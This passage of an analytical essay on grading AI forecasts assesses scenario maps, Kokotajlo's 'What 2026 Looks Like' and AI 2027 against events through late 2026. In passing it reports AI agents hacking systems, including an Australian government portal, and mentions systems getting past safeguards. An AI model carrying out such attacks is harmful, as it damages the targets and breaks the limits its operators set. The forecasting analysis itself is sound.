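Signposts are even harder to score, because a correct warning can come too late. If a signpost appears a year before rapid AI progress but a government needs 18 months to train enough auditors, the auditors will be ready six months too late. The grader needs an estimate, made before the event, of how long training would take, since afterwards anyone can claim they would have moved faster. She also has to count false alarms, because a group that names 50 signposts will nearly always be able to find one that appeared in time.

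### Vague claims and friendly graders

For the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, prominent Americans predicted the next 100 years. Rejeski and Olson quote some predictions that they consider surprisingly accurate. One was that every well-to-do man would have a telephone at home, which anyone can check. Another was "The entire world will be open to trade", which is true or false depending on how much weight a grader gives to tariffs and sanctions. A few selected successes also don't show how many of the other predictions failed.

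Scenario writers may also disagree about what their scenarios mean. The European Environment Agency describes a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research in which observers found three contradictory interpretations of the same scenario axes. The project went ahead anyway, and its publications treated the axes differently. A grader would have to choose one interpretation, and that choice could decide the result.

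Choosing which claims to score after the outcome is known is a subtler problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* notes that events may seem more predictable in hindsight than they were. A grader who knows that a law has passed will easily find nodes that seem to anticipate it, and may overlook nodes that pointed to other outcomes.

Scenario network maps are especially exposed to this. In the method List describes in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, users remove scenarios that become irrelevant as history unfolds, and these will include many of the map's failures. A group that wants to score its map should save a dated copy, with a list of the claims to be graded, and revise a separate copy.

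A scenario's author is a poor grader, even if she is honest, because she remembers what she meant and can interpret a vague phrase to fit whatever happened. Two outsiders who grade separately, without knowing who wrote the map, would be more reliable, and how often they disagreed would show how vague the claims were.

The people who supply the measurements can also have a conflict of interest. RAND gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model.

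### Warnings that prevent what they describe

The Hart–Rudman Commission also warned of a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. If officials had acted on the warning and stopped the attack, the commission might now seem to have exaggerated.

Audits could have the same effect on a forecast of a serious AI incident. If a map gave the incident a 70 per cent chance and no incident occurred after an audit law passed, the score would be 0.49 whether the audits prevented the incident or the forecast was too high.

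Several kinds of evidence could tell these two cases apart:

- Officials cited the warning when they acted, and they acted early enough to make a difference.
- The action blocked the route on the map. For example, auditors' records show faults that could have let a system get past its safeguards, and developers then fixed them.
- Incidents continued where nobody acted, such as in countries without audits or at developers that the law does not cover.

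The last kind of evidence is the most persuasive, although developers the law does not cover may also differ in other ways from those it does. Without any such evidence, forecasters could excuse any failed forecast by claiming that the warning worked.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving a separate probability for each policy beforehand. If they had given an incident a 70 per cent chance without required audits and a 30 per cent chance with them, the grader would use the second figure, and the score would be 0.09. This is fairer, but it still doesn't show that the audits worked, because a rival who had said 30 per cent with or without required audits would get the same score.

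Publishing a forecast can also help make it come true. RAND points to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies adopted it as a shared target, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that advanced AI will come soon can likewise attract money and researchers, which may bring it sooner.

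### Why nobody has validated forecasts of AGI

RAND concludes that forecasts of AGI lack nearly everything needed to score them. AGI has not arrived, so forecasts of its date have no track record. In one analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from past predictions that had failed. No evidence shows how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

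Small teams or individuals build the computer models that shape expectations, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test how the results change under different assumptions. Critics have examined the main assumptions of the best-known model, Biological Anchors, which estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the human brain. RAND wants independent teams to go further by replicating such models, building rival ones and searching for scenarios in which the models' predictions fail.

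It also recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which can reveal forecasters' errors before AGI exists. In an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters were still too cautious.

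But as RAND acknowledges, people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. On a map, the milestones are the early nodes. If they arrive when forecasters expected, we have reason to trust the forecasts for those nodes, but the arrows from there to AGI remain untested.

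## How AI scenarios and maps compare with what happened

Hardly any AI scenario or map has gone through these checks. Two stories by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues have the most published grading, much of it by the same people. Nobody seems to have graded most of the maps since their publication. Where no published evaluation exists, the comparisons below are new and labeled as such. They deserve less weight because no second grader has checked them.

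### The 2009 roadmap

The 13 experts who met in 2009 hoped to set out milestones along an agreed path to human-level AI. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, they ended up with seven tasks, each tied to a particular environment, on a grid whose axes came from two theories of how children develop. The organisers compared the problem to climbing a mountain with many paths, where it is hard to tell which is easiest.

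Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote in 2019 that AI had arguably completed up to half of the milestones. With seven tasks, that means at most three. No later evaluation seems to exist, so the last column of this table is a new comparison:

| Task | Place on the grid | Late 2026 (new comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning video games in general | All levels | Arguable, depending on how many unfamiliar games count |
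| Understanding scenes and stories | Lower middle to high | Probably met |
| Learning at preschool | Lower middle | No clear demonstration |
| Reading comprehension | Middle to high | Probably met |
| Learning at school | Middle to high, with more use of tools | Arguable: met for written exams, but not for lessons |
| Making coffee in a strange house (the Wozniak test) | High | No agreed result |
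| Doing the jobs people do for pay (the Nilsson test) | Highest | Not met |

The last row is the clearest. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even these unusually bullish forecasters did not think it had already arrived, and many paid jobs are manual rather than white-collar.

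On this reading, AI has completed between two and four of the seven tasks, hardly more than in 2019. AI has improved far more since then than the count suggests, because seven broad tasks are too few to capture most of the progress. The total can also change by two depending on how strict the grader is.

The grid also has no dates or arrows, so nobody can check it for timing or causes. AI systems did well in written exams first, whereas anyone who read the grid as a sequence of stages would have expected them to learn like a small child before passing exams. The organisers had concluded that AI could advance along many paths, so the mistake is in that reading and not in the workshop's work.

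### Canaries, ratings and a map without dates

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed three canaries, abilities meant to give early warning of human-level AI. No one seems to have published an evaluation of these either, and doing so would be hard because the canaries have no dates or tests. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's allergy and leaves nuts out of a recipe shows one of the three, flexible memory, in a single case, but nobody has said how many cases would be enough.

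A new comparison with the events of late 2026 suggests that the canaries have not served as warnings. That November, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier because of a report that AI was speeding up research inside one company, not because any of the three abilities had arrived. That evidence was much closer to RAND's signpost, the automation of AI research.

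The ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected in 2022 are also ungraded. They are not probabilities, so they cannot have a Brier score. But a grader can ask whether the conditions that respondents rated highest look the most like the world of 2026. These are new comparisons:

- **Diffusion.** Respondents thought a multipolar world, with leading companies in several countries, more plausible than a centralised one. They look right so far. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group behind AI 2027 put the top American company no more than two months ahead of its rivals. In August the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the leaders.
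- **International governance.** Weak, moderate and strong governance got similar ratings, so almost any outcome would fit. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes a new UN dialogue on AI and a declaration from the Delhi summit, but also summits with informal rules, agendas set by the host and a makeshift secretariat. That looks weak, or moderate at best.
- **Timeline.** Respondents favoured 20 to 40 years over less than 20. If the November forecasts are even roughly right, they favoured the wrong period. But these are forecasts too, and the respondents' shorter period runs to 2042.
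- **Many agents.** Kilian and colleagues reported confidence in a future with many interacting AI systems and growing uncertainty about a single powerful one. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) describes hacking by OpenAI's agents, including an attack on an Australian government portal, and similar reports from other laboratories. This fits the first picture better than the second.

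The ratings concern the moment when advanced AI arrives, so a world that looks multipolar in 2026 could still become centralised before then.

Gruetzemacher's method for putting dates on a map is the most elaborate, but it offers even less to compare with what happened. The dates on his 2019 example map were random, and there seems to be no published evaluation of the forecasts in his 2020 dissertation.

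### What 2026 Looks Like

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* celebrates its accuracy, with three exceptions:

| Kokotajlo's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI first beats humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
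| AI-generated propaganda increases | The increase failed to materialise |

The restriction on chips is the most impressive governance forecast in any of these scenarios, because Kokotajlo named a specific policy before the government adopted it. But his date was about a year and a half too late, and to an official relying on the forecast, that error could matter more than his being right about the policy.

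Both events whose dates he got wrong came sooner than he expected. He also overestimated how effective AI propaganda would be. He had admitted that it was less effective than feared, and he confirmed in a comment on an article in Second Thoughts that he was referring to this scenario.

The evaluation on Astral Codex Ten is not independent, because Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, later wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Readers also can't calculate a success rate from a list of exceptions without knowing the total number of claims.

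### How the writers of AI 2027 graded it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, so it is fairer to score than most scenarios. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give readers a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely.

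The year in the title of AI 2027 causes confusion. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median dates, with even chances of an earlier or later arrival, were somewhat later. The medians are later because the possible dates stretch far into the future. If 2027 has a 20 per cent chance and no other year has more than 15, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence does not arrive then.

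In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. For each number in the story, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. If the story puts an event 12 months after publication and it takes 18, for example, the pace is 12/18, or 67 per cent. These were some of the results:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
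| Annual rate of revenue at the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall pace was about 65 per cent, but this depends on how the team combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, whereas treating all 15 predictions separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team preferred the less flattering category figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which is a sensible reason.

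One result is ambiguous because the graph that the team published with the scenario in 2025 contained an error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Progress on this measure was 66 per cent as fast as the published graph predicted, and 104 per cent as fast as a corrected version predicted. A strict grader would use the published graph, because forecasters who can correct a forecast afterwards can usually find a reason to do so. The team reported both figures.

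The team judged most of the descriptive claims to be on pace. Personal AI assistants appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find regular users, as predicted. Coding agents worked more independently, though not especially through office messaging services. But some claims were too easy or too vague to earn much credit. The team admitted that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true at publication. One reader complained that "frequently updated" models could mean almost anything. Another, commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong, noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

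### A score that kept changing

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its February estimate of AI progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with 75 as a rough single figure. It had also changed the questions, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the disappointing coding score, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two totals how much of the rise came from faster AI progress and how much from the changed questions.

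AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up the research that improves AI, which the team calls uplift. Uplift was the most important number to grade and also the hardest. In February its pace was only 17 per cent of the forecast. Second Thoughts emphasised this figure, arguing that uplift mattered more than benchmark scores or data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mostly from a correction to the starting point. To use invented figures, suppose the team had believed that uplift was 1.3 in April 2025 and expected it to rise to 1.5. If it really began at 1.1 and rose by the same amount, it would reach 1.3, and a grader who measured from the original estimate would find no progress.

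Their explanation is plausible, but misjudging the present is still a forecasting error, and an official who planned around an uplift of 1.5 would have been wrong.

In November, actual progress on the same measure went from far behind the AI 2027 forecast to ahead of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the forecast.

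Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to a factor of 1.7 or more by November. If METR is right, the Brier score for that forecast is at least (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. But METR's estimate covers only one company and is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range could remove the five-month lead.

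Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance slightly below 50 per cent and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also argued that past predictive failures matter less than what happens next, which is a fair point about urgency. But Lifland and colleagues' model gave a 4 per cent chance to what they now believe, and that is useful evidence for an official deciding how much to trust the next update.

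### Outside graders and other forecasters

Outsiders have graded AI 2027 less systematically. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was only about a month behind. But the scenario came out at the beginning of April, five months before the end of August, so a one-month delay means events were moving at 83 per cent of the predicted pace. The verdict was also more lenient than the team's own, since the best coding score was still far below 85 per cent.

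*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* took the opposite view. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the team's median dates at the time were all later than 2027, ranging from roughly 2028 to 2033. The discussion also raised doubts about one test of how well AI uses a computer, because faulty grading could make agents look better or worse than they are. People grading a scenario may therefore disagree because they disagree about the test.

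AI 2027 made much the same mistake as other forecasters about the coding test but did better on revenue. Participants in a forecasting survey on AI in 2025 predicted a score of 88 per cent on the same test by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while AI 2027 was close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Their mistakes are therefore likely to be related, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it looks.

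A reader of Second Thoughts raised the more basic objection that AI 2027 combines two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the first do little to confirm the second. The November evidence bears on this objection because it concerns the mechanism that is supposed to connect the two stories. However, faster research at one company is still a long way from the end of most office jobs.

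### Claims about governance

The next table collects claims about governance and society. It includes scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations and from the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2023). The outcomes are as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Source | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US restricts chip exports to China | What 2026 Looks Like (2021) | Mid-2024 | Happened in late 2022 | Published, by a later co-author |
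| AI propaganda increases | What 2026 Looks Like (2021) | By 2026 | Failed to materialise | Published, by a later co-author |
| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first | AI 2027 (2025) | Mid-2026 | Apparently not | Published, by its writers |
| The leading developer can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | AI 2027 (2025) | Mid-2026 | Not achieved | Published, by its writers |
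| AI matters more to the public | AI 2027 (2025) | 2026 | No rise in the chosen survey | Published, by its writers |
| Talk of an AI arms race largely fades | CFG, Plateau (2025) | Late 2026 | No, but progress didn't stall as the scenario assumes | New comparison |
| Major incidents remain rare, even in cybersecurity | CFG, Plateau (2025) | Early 2026 | Unclear for that period; serious incidents followed later in 2026 | New comparison |
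| Deepfakes push the US towards restricting open models | CFG, Big AI (2025) | 2027 | Not yet due | New comparison |
| The US, EU and China ban open release of the largest models | CFG, Plateau, second ending (2025) | First half of 2028 | Not yet due | New comparison |
| The world of 2030 | British government (2023) | 2030 | Not yet due | New comparison |

AI 2027 was most wrong about the public's attention to AI, according to its writers, but they suspect that they chose a poor measure. AI seems much more prominent to them than it was a year earlier, even though the survey shows no change. They could be right, since most Americans in another 2026 poll thought AI was developing too fast. The forecast still has to be scored on the chosen survey, because otherwise forecasters could replace any measure that showed they were wrong.

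In CFG's Plateau scenario, arms-race talk fades because AI hits technical limits and no longer seems likely to provide a decisive military advantage. In the scenario, capabilities have levelled off by late 2026 amid a shortage of investment. Instead, METR was reporting faster progress, and President Trump was warning that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Because capabilities did not plateau, the claim that a plateau would calm the rivalry remains untested. CFG gave the scenario no probability, so the fact that it didn't happen is not a forecasting error.

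Plateau was also right about some details. In that scenario, coding agents become routine for software teams by mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project rated its own similar prediction for early 2026 highly. Two scenarios with opposite endings can contain the same predictions for the next year, so an early success may not help show which of them is coming true.

The 2028 ban on open release will be a better test of how CFG thought governments would respond, but again only if the wave of automated hacking that causes it in the story happens first. For now the politics look unfavourable to a ban. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi Jinping, by contrast, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in November 2025, and Beijing was stepping up preparations for it by June 2026, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que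 EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi still discussed AI and agreed on the need for safety measures.

### Events that none of the maps contained

None of the four maps considered here includes the main governance events of 2025 and 2026. The 2009 grid, the canary graph and Gruetzemacher's example consist of tasks, abilities and technologies, so they have no place for political events. Kilian and colleagues included governance, but as general conditions such as "weak" or "strong", without events that could lead to either. This comparison is new and easy to make.

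One missing event is the voluntary accord of September 2026. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies agreed to internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the teams. On 3 December they returned to the White House and accepted deadlines. They promised to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). iDNES.cz adds that the independent committee is also supposed to meet by 31 January and assess whether the companies are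 keeping to the accord.

The small map used as an example throughout has the same gap. Its arrow runs from a serious incident to a federal law, but in 2026 a voluntary accord followed incidents. That order alone does not prove that the incidents caused the accord. A group revising the map would add the accord as a node and have to decide whether it makes a law more or less likely. The December promises leave the node for accepted audit standards (A) unresolved, because they cover only the companies' internal standards.

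Because of these deadlines, a group that drew its map in early December could assign a probability to each promise being kept and score its first forecasts within two months.

Another missing event is the executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws. Excélsior reports that Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, with an exception for rules that protect children. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years. The small morphological table for AI law listed only two conditions for state laws, "in force" and "overridden by the federal statute". An official using it in 2025 would have concluded that without a statute the state laws were safe. The table left out a third condition, in which the laws remain on the books while the federal government challenges them in court. Checking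 every pair of conditions for consistency could not have revealed it, because that check covers only conditions already in the table.

Some missing events are not serious omissions. Planners did not need to foresee, for example, that on the day of the accord Trump would also sign an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). But even this order could spoil a signpost. If an analyst measured the government's interest by counting mentions of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, that measure would collapse at the end of September 2026. Agencies must use the new term in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), so the analyst would have to count both terms.

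### Was governance harder to anticipate than capability?

The published grades suggest that governance is harder to forecast than technology and business. On the numerical measures, most of which concern technology and business, progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in AI 2027. The writers counted their forecasts of China's behaviour and the developers' security as misses.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A capability that arrives late still earns a pace of 65 or 75 per cent, but a policy that has not happened by its date earns nothing. A fairer, new comparison gives both kinds of claim the same test, which is whether the event happened by the stated date. There are 11 claims with grades clear enough to use:

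| Kind of claim | Happened by the date | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and business | Revenue, Diplomacy, length of coding tasks | Coding test, valuation, uplift |
| Governance and society | Chip exports | Propaganda, China's projects, security, public attention |

Three of the six claims about capability and business were successes, as was one of the five about governance and society. Three is a generous count, because the claim about the length of coding tasks succeeds only on the corrected graph. If the four successes had been spread at random among the 11 claims, governance and society would have had one or none about 35 per cent of the time, so the difference is no evidence that governance is harder to anticipate. The claims are also not a random sample, since the writers chose both what to predict and what to grade.

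A better reason to distrust these scenarios on governance is that their writers increasingly leave governance out of the forecast. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecast dates would assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible. Until then, some members of the team had allowed for government intervention and others had not. The new rule is clearer and lets the team compare policies against a common baseline. But if governments or companies slow AI down, the dates no longer apply and nobody can score them for accuracy.

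AI 2027 leaves this question open, with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. It is not yet clear which one events will follow. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Trump rejected the idea. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An official can learn from the scenario how important the choice is, but not how likely each ending is.

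### Networks and single stories

The record cannot show whether scenario networks do better than single stories. Nobody seems to have scored an AI scenario map with dated forecasts, and both graded stories come from Kokotajlo and people who work with him, so their success or failure could be due to his judgement rather than the story format.

The grading shows why a single story is hard to update. The AI 2027 team writes a detailed course of events, later estimates how fast reality is moving along it, and stretches or shortens the rest to match. This assumes that events will follow the same course and that only their speed is uncertain. In fact, the parts moved separately. Revenue was ahead from the beginning. The valuation of the leading company was far behind in February and about on trend a few months later. China did not merge its AI projects. A single figure such as 75 per cent hides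 these differences, and slowing the whole story down would only postpone a Chinese merger that may never happen. With a map, the team could have changed the nodes for China without changing those for revenue.

A forecast divided into parts can still be wrong. The computing-power model Biological Anchors is built from separate parts, like a network. According to Alexander's review, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong, the model's forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close. But it used a figure of 30 per cent a year for efficiency gains from better algorithms, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. That error alone was large enough to make the model's final date badly wrong, because over five years the first rate multiplies efficiency by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, and the second by 3⁵, or 243.

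The structure of Ajeya Cotra's model let Alexander see which part had failed and trace the mistake to a study of progress on a single, relatively easy task. Cotra had said she was least sure of that part.
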